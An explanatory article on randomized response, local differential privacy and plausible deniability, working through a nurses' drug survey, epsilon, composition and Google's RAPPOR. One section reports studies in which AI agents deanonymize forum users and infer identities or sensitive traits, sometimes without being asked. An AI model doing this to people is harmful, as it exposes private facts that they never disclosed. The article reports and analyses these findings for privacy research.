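# Can Added Noise Protect People from AI Inference and Fabrication? Randomized Response, Local Differential Privacy and Plausible Deniability

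## Randomized response and the three ways people are exposed

Randomized response is a survey technique for questions that people would rather not answer. Before replying, each person privately uses a chance device, such as a coin, which sometimes replaces the true answer with a random one. The interviewer doesn't see the result of the coin flip, so they cannot tell whether a "yes" is the person's true answer or a random one. Over many people the random answers average out, so the interviewer can still estimate how common the sensitive trait is.

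The idea dates from 1965, when Warner's *Randomized Response* addressed a long-standing problem in surveys. Some people refuse to answer awkward questions, and others agree to take part and then lie. Reassurance has limited effect, since many people will not confide in a stranger or write a confidential statement on a sheet with their name on it. Warner proposed asking for less information, with questions whose answers "reveal less even to the interviewer".

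Software companies now apply the same technique to data from phones and browsers. But AI systems can deduce private facts from other traces a person leaves, and they can produce convincing pictures and recordings of things the person never did. Whether a coin flip can protect people from either depends on exactly what the flip determines.

### One survey with two coins

Suppose a researcher asks 1,000 nurses whether they have used an illegal drug in the past year. Each nurse flips a coin in private. If it lands heads, she answers truthfully. If it lands tails, she flips again and says "yes" for heads and "no" for tails, whatever the truth. The researcher counts 400 yeses.

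About 500 nurses got tails on the first flip, and about half of them, 250, said yes because of the second coin. The other 150 of the 400 yeses came from the 500 or so who answered truthfully, so about 30% of that group said yes. Since the coin picked those 500 at random, 30% is also the estimate for all 1,000. In general, if a share *y* of people say yes, the estimated true share is 2 × (*y* − 1/4). Bogomolny's *How to Ask an Embarrassing Question* derives this formula in the same way. For the nurses, it gives 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30.

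If 300 nurses have used drugs, about 150 of them got heads and said so, and another 75 said yes because of the second coin. Of the 700 who have not used drugs, about 350 got tails, and about 175 of those had to say yes. So about 175 of the 400 yeses come from nurses who have not used drugs, and nothing in the replies distinguishes them from the other 225. A yes is some evidence of drug use, since drug users say it three times as often as the others do, but it doesn't prove that the nurse who said it has used drugs. A no doesn't prove that a nurse hasn't, because about 75 of the 600 noes come from drug users.

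Warner's own device was a spinner. The interviewer marks the dial so that the pointer lands on "A", for people with the trait, with probability *p*, and on "B", for everyone else, with probability 1 − *p*. The respondent spins unobserved and says only whether the pointer landed on her own group. If the true share of A is π, the chance of a yes is

π*p* + (1 − π)(1 − *p*),

and solving for π gives the estimate

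(*p* − 1 + *y*) / (2*p* − 1).

With *p* = 0.75 and *y* = 0.40, the result is again 0.30. The two-coin method is equivalent to Warner's spinner with three quarters of the dial marked A, because in both designs a person with the trait says yes three times in four and a person without it one time in four. At *p* = 1 the procedure becomes an ordinary direct question, and at *p* = 1/2 the replies carry no information.

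The doubt makes the estimate less precise. The nurses' 30% has a standard error of about three percentage points, compared with about one and a half for 1,000 honest answers to a direct question. In Warner's example, where half the population has the trait and *p* is 0.75, the researcher needs about 400 respondents for a standard error of five points, instead of the 100 needed with direct questioning.

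That comparison assumes that people answer the direct question honestly, but randomized response exists because they often don't. Warner therefore also calculated what happens when they lie. Suppose 60% of a population has the trait, and one in ten of those people denies it when asked directly. A direct survey of 1,000 people would underestimate the share by about six percentage points, and a larger sample wouldn't correct this. Randomized response with *p* = 0.7 has a mean squared error (bias and random scatter combined) only 40% as large. With *p* = 0.6, which gives respondents more protection, the error is 62% larger than the direct survey's. If both surveys had 2,000 respondents, Warner calculated, the *p* = 0.6 design would have an error 16% smaller than the direct survey's. All these figures assume that everybody cooperates once the spinner is used. Warner called this "primarily an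 empirical question", and researchers have since run survey experiments on it.

### Adding noise before or after the data leave

In the nurses' survey, the noise is added before anyone else hears the answer. This is the local model of differential privacy, a mathematical standard that limits how much an analysis may depend on any one person's data. Local differential privacy, the formal version of this model, caps how much more likely any report can be under one true answer than under another. In the central model, people give their true data to a collector, who adds noise to the statistics before publishing them.

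The central and local models differ in who could see a person's true data. *Models Matter* (Smart, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a non-profit that gathers patients' medical records for research. Under the central model, a hacker, an employee, a police force with a court order, or an outside organization with which the non-profit shares its data could learn a patient's medical history. Only the published charts are protected. Under the local model with strong noise, none of them could learn the history from the non-profit, because it never had it. The US Census Bureau used the central model for its 2020 census. Google and Apple have used the local model to study browser data from Chrome and Safari.

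Results can be more accurate when people trust a collector with their true answers. In the nurses' survey, the coins alone typically throw the estimated number of drug users off by about 27 people. A trusted collector with the true answers could hide each nurse's contribution to the published total about as well by adding a random error of a person or two. Fioretto, Van Hentenryck and Ziani (2024), in *Differential Privacy Overview and Fundamental Techniques*, add that a central collector can inspect the raw data and run more complex analyses, which is often hard or impossible with locally noised reports. They also warn that one breach of a single store of true answers can expose everybody. Local noise, however, depends on each person's device carrying out the procedure correctly.

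### Disclosure, inference and fabrication

Both models concern data that a person hands over. People are also harmed over private matters in other ways, and it helps to distinguish three of them.

Disclosure happens when someone reveals a private record. For example, if a pharmacy emails a customer's prescription list to the wrong address, a stranger learns what the customer takes. *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2023) includes a larger case, in which the British health service decided to share the mental health records and HIV diagnoses of 1.6 million patients with Google for a model meant to detect kidney injury.

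Inference happens when someone deduces a private fact from other information. In *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, Dwork and Roth (2014) give the example of a man who buys bread regularly for years and then almost stops. An analyst with his shopping history concludes, without seeing his medical file, that he probably has type 2 diabetes. Dwork and Roth point out that the man is harmed whether the analyst is right or wrong.

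Language models make this sort of deduction cheap. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had publicly linked their LinkedIn pages. They summarized the users' posts, removed direct identifiers and gave the summaries to an AI agent with web search. The agent correctly named 226 users, at a cost of one to four dollars a profile. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who link their LinkedIn pages are easier to find than people who are trying to hide. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) report that agents can piece together an identity from individually harmless cues, sometimes without being asked to identify anyone.

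Fabrication happens when someone makes false material about a person. For example, a student might clone a teacher's voice from a recorded lesson and share a clip of racist remarks that the teacher never made. Lee and colleagues list real incidents, including cloned celebrity voices making racist remarks and deepfake pornography (synthetic sexual images that use a real person's likeness) of the Twitch streamer QTCinderella. Unlike the analyst who draws a wrong conclusion about the bread buyer from real data, the student has invented the data.

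*Unmitigated?* (2026), a review of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, divides the risks differently, putting leaks of memorized personal data and inferences about individuals under a single heading. One company response it quotes shows why the two are worth separating. Testers at Microsoft found that a model inferred sensitive attributes from users' voices, most often personality traits and region of origin, in 27% of test prompts. Instructing the model not to do so cut the rate to 0.4%. No record had leaked, so securing records would not have helped, and Microsoft's instruction would not apply to a model run by someone else.

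Lee and colleagues sorted 321 documented AI privacy incidents into twelve types of risk. Their "aggregation" category covers most of what counts as inference above, though some inferred facts fall under "disclosure", and their "distortion" category covers false material. In 298 of the incidents, AI had created the risk or made it worse. They judge that existing technical protections, including differential privacy, address only some of these risks. Zeide (2025), in *Expanding the paradigm*, notes that generative AI can both surface sensitive inferences about people and produce realistic content that is entirely made up.

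Differential privacy has a deliberately narrower target. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer, which leads an insurer to raise the premiums of a man it knows smokes. He is worse off, but the study would have reached the same finding without him, so by their definition it has not leaked his information. The promise covers only what follows from a person's taking part, not everything that others might work out about the person.

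### Two kinds of deniability

Writers on randomized response often say that it gives people "plausible deniability", and the phrase covers two things that can come apart.

Ruth, one of the 400 nurses who said yes, has formal deniability. A nurse who has never used drugs could have given the same answer, and the coins set a known limit on how strongly the answer counts against her. This is mathematically true whether or not anyone believes her.

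Accepted deniability depends on how other people respond. Ruth has it if her manager sees her yes, finds "that was the coin" credible, and acts accordingly. But he may never have heard of the two coins, or may think that innocent people would have found a way to say no. He may simply not want to risk keeping her on the ward. His response can affect Ruth's working life even though the calculation stays the same. Losing her place on the ward would be just as bad for her if she were one of the 175 who had never used drugs and said yes only because of the second coin.

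Warner saw a related gap in 1965 between a design's statistics and how it appears to people. He described a second design, in which the spinner points to "true" or "false" and the respondent makes a true or false statement about her group to match. It is statistically identical to the first, but he thought it would seem to respondents "quite a different model", since it requires some people to tell an outright lie. Warner was concerned with whether respondents would cooperate, though an observer's reaction to a denial may depend just as much on how the procedure looks from outside.

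### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that noise protects Ruth runs through five premises, and it needs all of them.

1. One noisy report reveals little. Ruth's yes may shift an observer's opinion of her, but the coins limit how far.
2. This stays true over many reports. The researcher may come back next month with the same question, or with a related one about painkillers or sick leave. The premise requires that the answers taken together still leave real doubt about Ruth.
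3. The noised report is the observer's only source. Ruth's manager may also have her shift records, her public posts and the talk of her colleagues. Privacy researchers call everything of this sort auxiliary information, and the premise treats it as absent or as harmless.
4. Observers respect the doubt. Those who see the yes understand that it may be the coin's doing, and they treat Ruth as they would treat someone whose answer they did not know.
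5. The harm depends on being believed. Deniability works by making a claim less credible, so it can help only where credibility is what does the damage. If a colleague circulates a fabricated video of Ruth taking drugs, the premise implies that she is safe once viewers accept that it is fake.

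## How much one noisy answer can reveal

Premise 1 is that Ruth's manager learns little from her yes, because the coins limit how far one answer can shift his opinion of her. Whether that is true depends on how often chance replaces the truth, which the privacy budget ε (epsilon) measures. Organizations use some values of ε at which the premise clearly holds, and others at which a yes reveals almost as much as a direct admission.

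### The definition

In the two-coin survey, drug users say yes three times as often as non-users, so a yes has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favor of drug use. A no has the same ratio in favor of non-use.

Local differential privacy (LDP) caps these ratios. Acharya, Bonawitz and colleagues (2019), in *Context-Aware Local Differential Privacy*, define it as follows. Take any procedure that turns a person's true value *x* into a report, and write Q(S | *x*) for the probability that the report falls in some set S. The procedure is ε-locally differentially private if

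Q(S | *x*) ≤ e^ε × Q(S | *x′*)

for every pair of true values *x* and *x′* and every set S of possible reports.

If ε is 0, each report is just as probable under one truth as under another, so the reports carry no information about the truth. If ε is 1, a report can be at most e (about 2.72) times as probable under one truth as under another. Because the condition covers every possible report, a procedure fails it if even one rare report reveals too much.

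The largest ratio in the two-coin survey is 3, so e^ε = 3 and ε is the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Writing the cap as a power of e is convenient when people answer more than once, because multiplying the ratios adds their exponents.

The blog post *Randomized response, differential privacy, and the elusive biased coin* translates ε into a chance of lying. If everyone gives the false answer with probability *q*, the likelihood ratio is (1 − *q*)/*q*, and ε is its logarithm. The nurses' *q* is 1/4, which two flips of an ordinary coin can produce. A surveyor who wants another value can use uneven dice, or a phone, which can generate random numbers with any probability. Biased coins hardly exist, according to the post, because the physics of flipping makes nearly any coin fair.

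### From the manager's prior to his posterior

Bayes' rule turns this cap on reports into a cap on what an observer can conclude. Suppose that before seeing Ruth's answer, her manager gives probability *p* to her having used drugs. After he sees a yes, Bayes' rule gives

P(user | yes) = P(yes | user) × *p* / P(yes)

P(non-user | yes) = P(yes | non-user) × (1 − *p*) / P(yes).

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(yes) and leaves

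posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds.

The likelihood ratio is at most e^ε, so the posterior odds are at most e^ε times the prior odds. Acharya and colleagues prove this for any two true values and any prior. The limit on how far Ruth's answer can move the manager is the same whether he formed his prior from gossip, shift records or nothing. The bound doesn't limit the prior itself, which may already be high.

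If the manager starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that someone uses drugs, his odds are 1:9. A yes triples them to 3:9, or 25%. If he starts at 1%, a yes takes him to 2.9%. If he starts at the survey's own estimate of 30%, his odds rise from 3:7 to 9:7, or 56%. This matches the head count, in which 225 of the 400 yeses came from drug users.

A manager who began at 10% would move to 30% because of the survey's published estimate, and then to 56% because of Ruth's answer. Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, most of whom worked at the US Census Bureau, would count only the second step against her privacy (*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy*, 2022). They object to comparing an observer's beliefs before and after a publication, because that treats general knowledge as a breach. They ask instead what the observer would have concluded if the collector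 had replaced the person's record with some fixed one. Replacing Ruth's answer would hardly have changed the 30% estimate.

The table shows how much a single yes can reveal. It assumes that each person answers truthfully with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε) and falsely otherwise, which makes the likelihood ratio exactly e^ε. The last column gives the standard error, in percentage points, of the estimate from a survey of 1,000 nurses of whom 30% have used drugs.

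| ε | Likelihood ratio of a yes | Chance of a false answer | A 1% prior becomes | A 10% prior becomes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 47.5% | 1.1% | 10.9% | 32 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 26.9% | 2.7% | 23.2% | 3.4 |
| ln 3 (1.10) | 3 | 25% | 2.9% | 25% | 3.1 |
| 4 | 54.6 | 1.8% | 35.5% | 85.8% | 1.5 |
| 8 | 2,981 | 0.03% | 96.8% | 99.7% | 1.5 |

At ε = ln 3, a yes can fairly be called deniable. In a hospital where 100 of 1,000 nurses have used drugs, 75 users and 225 non-users say yes. Most of the nurses who say yes could therefore truthfully say that the coin determined their answer.

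At ε = 4, about 98 of the 100 users say yes, but only about 16 of the 900 non-users do, so the same excuse is probably false. It remains plausible only where the trait is rare. If just 10 of the 1,000 nurses have used drugs, the yeses come from about 10 users and 18 non-users. In general, a yes is more likely true than false once e^ε exceeds the odds against the trait. The threshold is about ε = 2.2 for a 10% prior and ε = 4.6 for a 1% prior.

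At ε = 8, the expected number of false yeses among 900 non-users is 0.3. Each non-user still has about a one in 3,000 chance of giving a yes, so a yes remains deniable in the strict, formal sense. But "deniable" is no longer an apt word for either prior in the table. It would be apt only if the trait were very rare. If one person in a million has the trait, a yes leaves the probability that the respondent has it at about 0.3%.

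Raising ε from ln 3 to 4 halves the standard error. Raising it from 4 to 8 reduces the error very little, because at 4 the survey is already nearly as precise as 1,000 honest answers to a direct question. At ε = 0.1 the 1,000 answers are useless, and the researcher would need roughly 100,000 nurses to bring the error back to three points. Strong local noise therefore suits organizations that can collect answers from very many people.

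### A cleverer observer gets no further

Suppose the manager feeds Ruth's answer into an AI system that recommends either dismissing her or keeping her. The system has her answer but not the truth, so the probability that it recommends dismissal is

P(yes) × P(dismiss | yes) + P(no) × P(dismiss | no).

If Ruth has used drugs, P(yes) and P(no) are each at most e^ε times as large as they would be if she hadn't. The other two factors depend only on the system, which is the same in both cases. So the sum is also at most e^ε times as large, and a recommendation to dismiss her is no stronger evidence about her than the cap allows.

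Researchers call this property post-processing, and Acharya and colleagues prove it for any algorithm that works on the report. The proof holds whatever the attacker's computing power or ingenuity, so even an AI system built decades from now can learn no more from Ruth's one yes than her manager can work out by hand.

Few privacy protections come with a mathematical cap on how much they can leak. Engineers often judge a system safe because the best known attacks on it have failed. Swanberg, Annamalai and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Framework for Adversary-Aware Differential Privacy Bounds* that a failed attack establishes only a lower bound on the leakage, and a better attack could overturn the judgment. They mention AI models trained with ε between a hundred and a billion that have so far withstood attempts to reconstruct the training data. At such values the cap is far too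 loose to explain why these attacks failed or to guarantee that future ones will fail.

The guarantee depends on the noise being what the designer intended. If a phone's random numbers are predictable, or its software sometimes skips the coin flip, the cap fails. Engineers can look for such faults by attacking their own system. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that an attack that extracts more than the stated ε permits exposes a mistake in the software or the calculation, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the guarantee holds. The post-processing guarantee also covers only the report, so it doesn't limit what the manager's AI system can learn from Ruth's public posts.

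### Error rates for an accuser

The cap can also do without the manager's prior, which nobody else can observe. Suppose he has to label every nurse as a user or a non-user from her answer alone. He can make two kinds of error, a false alarm, when he accuses a non-user, and a miss, when he clears a user. Acharya and colleagues prove that a procedure satisfies ε-LDP exactly when every possible way of labelling people obeys two inequalities:

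false alarm rate + e^ε × miss rate ≥ 1

e^ε × false alarm rate + miss rate ≥ 1.

When ε is ln 3, a manager who accuses everyone who said yes wrongly accuses 25% of the non-users and misses 25% of the users, so both sums equal exactly 1. If he will accept a false alarm rate of at most 5%, the second inequality means that any method of reading the answers will miss at least 85% of the users. He can reach that limit by picking one in five of the nurses who said yes at random and accusing only them. This identifies 15% of the users and wrongly accuses 5% of the non-users.

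At ε = 4, by contrast, an accuser who takes every yes as true would wrongly accuse fewer than 2% of the non-users and miss fewer than 2% of the users. At ε = 8, both rates are about 0.03%.

Kifer and colleagues connect this reading to ordinary statistical testing, where a researcher trades off a test's significance level (its false alarm rate) against its power (the share of real cases it catches). Differential privacy limits how much power a test can have at each significance level.

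According to Swanberg and colleagues, when the two possibilities are equally likely beforehand, an attacker guesses right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% for ε = 1. They consider this a poor guide to many practical risks in large systems, such as someone partly reconstructing a whole set of records, but the correct model for randomized response.

### Why two coins are the best device for the job

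For a yes-or-no question, no chance device can protect nurses as well as the two coins do and also give a better estimate. Acharya and colleagues prove that Warner's design, with the truthful answer given probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), is the best possible by every measure of usefulness that further scrambling of the data cannot increase. Nearly any sensible measure has that property.

This is because the researcher could imitate any other procedure with the same ε by scrambling the answers from Warner's design again. Suppose a rival device makes people lie one time in three. Its likelihood ratio is 2, which is within the cap of 3. The researcher can produce statistically identical data by collecting the two-coin answers and reversing one in six of them at random, since 1/4 × 5/6 + 3/4 × 1/6 = 1/3. Random reversals add no information about the nurses, so the rival's data can't be more useful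 than the two-coin answers. At ε = ln 3, the researcher can therefore get a more precise estimate only by surveying more nurses.

This result applies only to questions with two answers. *Extremal Mechanisms for Local Differential Privacy* (2014) covers a multiple-choice version in which a person gives the true answer with probability e^ε/(*k* − 1 + e^ε), where *k* is the number of options, and otherwise picks one of the others at random. With ten options and ε = ln 3, people answer truthfully only 25% of the time and give each of the nine wrong answers about 8% of the time. The paper includes a proof that this procedure is the best by one standard measure of usefulness when ε is above a certain threshold. Below the threshold, other designs can do better.

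### One coin instead of two

A simpler survey uses a single coin. Each nurse flips it, says yes if it lands tails, and answers truthfully if it lands heads. Among the 1,000 nurses, all 300 drug users say yes whatever the coin shows, and so do about 350 of the 700 non-users, making about 65% in total. The researcher doubles that share, subtracts 100%, and again gets 30%.

A yes is weaker evidence here than with two coins. Its likelihood ratio is 2, because a user always says yes and a non-user says yes half the time. A manager who thinks there is a 10% chance that someone is a user would raise that to 18% after a yes, instead of 25%. The estimate is about as precise, with a standard error of 3.0 points instead of 3.1.

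But a "no" proves that the person doesn't use drugs, since no drug user ever gives that answer. A non-user says "no" with probability 1/2 and a user with probability 0, so LDP would require 1/2 ≤ e^ε × 0, which is false for every finite ε. The one-coin survey therefore doesn't satisfy LDP for any finite ε, although it protects drug users better than the two-coin survey does.

This happens because the definition protects every true value equally, including "I have never used drugs". Acharya and colleagues propose a looser definition that lets a designer set a separate limit for each pair of true values. For the drug question, they let an answer reveal that someone has not used drugs, and cap only the ratio that would expose someone who has. The best procedure under that definition is the statistician Mangat's method, in which people with the sensitive trait always say yes and the others sometimes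 do. The one-coin survey is Mangat's method with a cap of 2.

Whether the permission is reasonable depends on the question. Few nurses would mind proof that they have never taken drugs. But if a union asked its members whether they voted for a strike, those who voted no might fear their colleagues, and those who voted yes might fear their employer. The one-coin survey would expose half of those who voted no.

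### What a false yes costs the innocent

Suppose Ruth has never used drugs, and she said yes because the second coin landed heads. If the researcher had asked her directly, she would have said no. Instead, her yes raises a manager's estimate of the chance that she is a drug user from 10% to 25%.

In a hospital where 10% of the 1,000 nurses have used drugs, 225 of the 900 non-users say yes by chance. The other 675 say no, and the manager's suspicion of each of them falls from 10% to 3.6%. The survey slightly helps non-users on average, lowering suspicion of them to 8.9%, but the quarter who say yes are worse off than if nobody had asked. If the manager removes from the ward anyone he thinks is more than 20% likely to be a user, he will remove 300 nurses, 225 of them non-users.

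Changing the design shifts this burden but doesn't remove it. With one coin, half of the non-users say yes, but the chance that each of them is a user rises only to 18%, below the manager's threshold. The other half are cleared completely. With a larger ε, fewer non-users give a false yes, but the manager has more reason to suspect those who do. At ε = 4, about 16 of the 900 non-users say yes, and the manager thinks each of them 86% likely to be a user. At ε = 8, a non-user has only about one chance in 3,000 of saying yes, but if she does, the manager has strong statistical grounds to disbelieve her denial. A company that gathered one such answer from each of a million people without the trait would expect about 335 false yeses.

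A designer could spare non-users false suspicion by making sure that none of them ever says yes. But a yes would then prove drug use, because only the false yeses of non-users protect users. This reliance on their false yeses gives non-users a reason to be wary of taking part, and some respondents do fear that others will misread a yes that chance produced.

### Deniability for invented records

A hospital that wants to share patient data can also publish synthetic records, which a statistical model generates from the real ones. *Plausible Deniability for Privacy-Preserving Data Synthesis* (Bindschaedler, Shokri and Gunter, 2017) gives "plausible deniability" a separate formal meaning for this case. The generator starts from one real record, the seed, keeps some of its details and redraws the rest at random. The hospital releases the result only if at least *k* real records, counting the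 seed, could each have produced it with similar probability, meaning that no two of these probabilities differ by more than a factor γ (gamma).

If *k* is 50 and γ is 4, someone who suspects that a synthetic record came from Ruth's file must consider at least 49 other patients whose files could have produced it, each at least a quarter as probably as hers. The factor γ limits a likelihood ratio, much as e^ε does for the nurses, but it compares different patients' files instead of one nurse's possible true answers. Ruth's coins would protect her even if she were the only nurse in the survey, because they make it possible for a non-user to answer yes. A synthetic record is deniable because other patients resemble the seed, so the hospital needs a large enough set of patients and must hold all their true records to run the test.

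The test also hides only whose record was the seed. If the generator always copies the seed's diagnosis, all 50 candidates share it, and anyone who can tell that Ruth is among them learns her diagnosis.

The test itself also leaks information, because whether a synthetic record passes depends on who else is in the data. Bindschaedler and colleagues address this by adding random noise to the threshold *k*. They prove that the resulting procedure satisfies a relaxed form of central differential privacy, in which the cap may fail with a very small probability.

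### What counts as a small ε

The main official guidance on interpreting ε is *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (SP 800-226; Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which the US standards agency NIST published as a draft in December 2023 and in final form in March 2025. In the draft, NIST reported a consensus that an ε of 1 or less provides strong privacy in most cases, and warned that large values may provide no meaningful privacy. Brännvall and colleagues summarize the final version as offering only loose starting points. They report that it cites one study in which an ε of 0.1 generally gives strong protection and values below 1 count as reasonable. It adds that many organizations have used values between 1 and 20, and that those near 20 do not always protect people in practice. When NIST announced the final version, co-author Gary Howarth said there were "many gray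 areas" and that an organization has to balance privacy against usefulness afresh each time.

For a single yes-or-no answer, the gray area is narrower than this suggests. At ε = 10, randomized response replaces the truth about once in 22,000 answers. At ε = 20, it does so about once in 485 million, which is too rare to make an answer deniable. In interviews for *We Need a Standard* (2025), five privacy experts regarded values of ε of 4 or less as common or ideal, two found values up to 10 reasonable for some uses, and one called anything above 10 "basically no privacy". The table suggests that even 4 is a lenient limit when the trait is fairly common and the observer can see an individual's answer.

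Experts can defend larger values of ε for other kinds of system because ε describes the worst case, and some systems rarely come near it. SYNTHIA's *Making Privacy Guarantees Meaningful in Synthetic Data*, an interview with two researchers at Lausanne University Hospital, gives an example in which a collector hides people's data with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise. The standard conversion from ε to risk implied that an attacker could succeed 99% of the time, but a more exact calculation put the maximum at 26%. With Gaussian noise, a single ε can exaggerate the danger because the most revealing outputs are improbable. Binary randomized response has only two outputs, yes and no, and each is exactly as revealing as ε allows, so a company that collects single bits from people's phones at ε = 8 can't use this defense.

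Researchers disagree about how much the difficulty of interpreting ε counts against differential privacy in general. *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025) questions whether any value except zero has a clear meaning, since the same large ε can leave one dataset much more exposed than another. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) criticizes organizations that use very loose settings and advertise their data as "DP-protected" without measuring what protection remains. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) replies that leakage is hard to estimate by any method, and that attacks and audits have made ε values easier to interpret. It also warns against trusting more people to get a smaller ε. On that view, a hospital might leave its nurses worse protected if it replaced their coins with a collector who knew all the true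 answers, just to advertise a smaller ε.

The European Data Protection Board's draft guidelines on anonymization (EDPB, 2026) ask, among other things, whether anyone can draw a "specific and meaningful" inference about a person from the data. The inference must be about an identifiable individual, be liable to affect that person's rights and interests, and depend on the data in question rather than on general knowledge alone. Brännvall and colleagues connect this test to ε through a footnote in the draft, which asks whether the data significantly change an observer's posterior belief in a way "on which an action could turn". They calculate that at ε = 1, an observer who starts at 1% ends no higher than 2.67%, while one who starts at 50% can reach about 73%. The cap on the change in odds is the same in both cases, but a manager who would ignore the rise to 2.67% might well take a nurse off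 the ward at 73%.

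## How repeated and linked answers weaken the protection

The researcher who surveyed Ruth's hospital wants to know whether drug use there is rising, so she asks the nurses the same question every month. Ruth flips the coins again each time, and no single answer reveals more than the first one did. But Premise 2 requires that a manager who collects all of Ruth's answers still have real doubt about her, and when she flips again for every answer, that doubt is usually gone within a year.

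### How the losses add up

Ruth's coins in one month don't affect her coins in the next, so the probability of a pair of answers is the product of the two separate probabilities. The likelihood ratios therefore multiply as well. If the reports *r*₁ and *r*₂ have privacy budgets ε₁ and ε₂, then

P(*r*₁, *r*₂ | user) / P(*r*₁, *r*₂ | non-user) ≤ e^ε₁ × e^ε₂ = e^(ε₁ + ε₂).

Under a rule called composition, the privacy budgets of all the reports about a person add up to a cap on what the reports can reveal together. The rule also covers reports on different questions, even if the questioner chooses each question after seeing the last answer.

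Suppose ε is 1, so that each answer is true with probability 0.73. If Ruth has used drugs and answers ten times with fresh noise, she will on average say yes about 7.3 times and no about 2.7 times. Each no cancels one yes, leaving a surplus of about 4.6 yeses, so the odds that she has used drugs typically grow by a factor of e^4.6, or about 100. A manager who first put the chance that she had used drugs at 10%, or odds of 1:9, would then put it at about 92%, or odds of 100:9.

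Ruth's actual record depends on luck. The table shows the possible records for ten answers at ε = 1.

| Yeses out of ten | Likelihood ratio | A 10% prior becomes | Share of users with this record | Share of non-users with this record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 or fewer | 0.14 or less | 1.5% or less | 3% | 90% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| 6 | 7.4 | 45% | 17% | 2.3% |
| 7 | 55 | 86% | 26% | 0.5% |
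| 8 | 403 | 97.8% | 27% | 0.07% |
| 9 | 2,981 | 99.7% | 16% | 0.005% |
| 10 | 22,026 | 99.96% | 4% | 0.0002% |

Only ten yeses or ten noes reach the cap of e^10 that composition allows, but a manager can identify most users from less extreme records. In a hospital with 100 users and 900 non-users, a manager who accuses every nurse with seven or more yeses will catch about 73 users and wrongly accuse about five non-users. Most non-users are better off than after one survey, because nine in ten of them now have answers that make them very unlikely to be users.

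Stronger noise delays this outcome. At ε = 0.1, a user would have to answer about 925 times before the odds typically grew a hundredfold. A phone that reports every day would reach that number in two and a half years.

The researcher could instead fix a total budget and divide it among the surveys. A total of 1 over ten months leaves 0.1 for each answer, which makes 47.5% of the answers false. If she pools all ten surveys of her 1,000 nurses, her estimate of the share of users has a standard error of about 10 points. She would do better to ask once with the whole budget, which would give a standard error of 3.4 points.

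### Remembering the noisy answer

When the question and the true answer stay the same, a simpler remedy is memoization. Ruth flips her coins once, writes down the result, and gives that answer whenever anyone asks. Repeating it reveals nothing new, so the likelihood ratio stays at 3.

*RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a system that Google built on this idea and used in its Chrome browser. The paper gives an example of what happens without it. If someone uses two fresh coins for each of 100 answers and says yes 75 times, the chance that the truth is "no" is about 1.4 × 10⁻²⁴. The 25 noes cancel 25 of the yeses, and each of the other 50 yeses triples the odds that the truth is "yes", for a total factor of 3⁵⁰.

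RAPPOR adds noise twice. For a single yes-or-no fact, the procedure is as follows.

1. The browser draws a permanent noisy answer. With probability 1 − *f* it records the truth, and otherwise it records yes or no at random. It stores the result and uses it in place of the truth from then on.
2. For each report, the browser adds fresh noise to the stored answer. It sends a yes with probability *q* if the stored answer is yes, and with a lower probability *p* if the stored answer is no.

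With *f* = 1/2, the first step is the nurses' two-coin method. If *q* is 0.75 and *p* is 0.5, one reported yes raises a manager's estimate from 10% to only 12%. A manager who collects thousands of reports can work out the stored answer, but even if it is a yes, the estimate rises to 25% and no further.

The second step adds fresh noise to each report because a stored answer can itself identify a device. A single stored "yes" is harmless because millions of browsers share it, but RAPPOR was designed for text such as the address of a homepage. The browser uses hash functions, which are fixed rules for turning text into numbers, to mark a few positions in a list of bits (128 in Chrome), and then adds noise to every bit. A scrambled pattern that long is almost certainly unique to one browser, so anyone who saw it twice would know that both reports came from the same browser. The fresh noise makes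 each report different, which makes tracking harder.

Google used RAPPOR to learn which homepages malicious software was installing without users' consent. It collected reports from about 14 million Chrome users a day, all of whom had agreed to send statistics. One report had an ε of about 0.53. Erlingsson and colleagues' formula gives an ε of about 2.04 for the permanent layer, which limits what any number of reports on the same homepage can reveal. An observer who initially thought there was a 10% chance that a user had a particular homepage could raise that estimate to at most 16% after one report and 46% after any number of reports. With this much noise, Google could detect a homepage only if more than about 14,000 of the users had it. It found 31 unexpected ones. The blogger Ted reports in *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* that Google has since deprecated RAPPOR.

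### When the facts change or overlap

Memoization works because the browser stores one answer for one true value. If the value changes, the browser has to draw and store a new answer, which gives the observer new evidence.

Erlingsson and colleagues describe an extreme case in which a system asks people for their age in days, every day. Each day's age is a new value with its own noise. But because everyone gets one day older each day, an observer can convert all of a person's reports into estimates of one birth date and average out the noise. They suggest that such a system stop collecting after a certain number of reports or increase the noise exponentially.

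A change in someone's answers can also reveal information. Suppose Ruth keeps one written answer for "user" and another for "non-user", and reports them without a second layer of noise. If she says no for a year and then yes, her manager still can't be sure whether she is a user now, but he knows her status has changed, because the same status always produces the same answer.

Related questions cause a similar problem. If the researcher asks about opioids, sleeping pills and missed shifts, Ruth draws separate noise for each. If all three depend on the same habit, her answers reveal almost as much as three fresh answers to one question, and with two coins the combined likelihood ratio can approach 27. Likewise, a person with Chrome on a phone, a laptop and a work computer has three permanent answers about the same homepage. For anyone who can link the three, the cap on the likelihood ratio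 rises from about 7.7 to about 460. Erlingsson and colleagues expected such linking to be difficult in practice, and they recommended using RAPPOR alongside ordinary safeguards such as deleting old data.

### Apple's daily allowance

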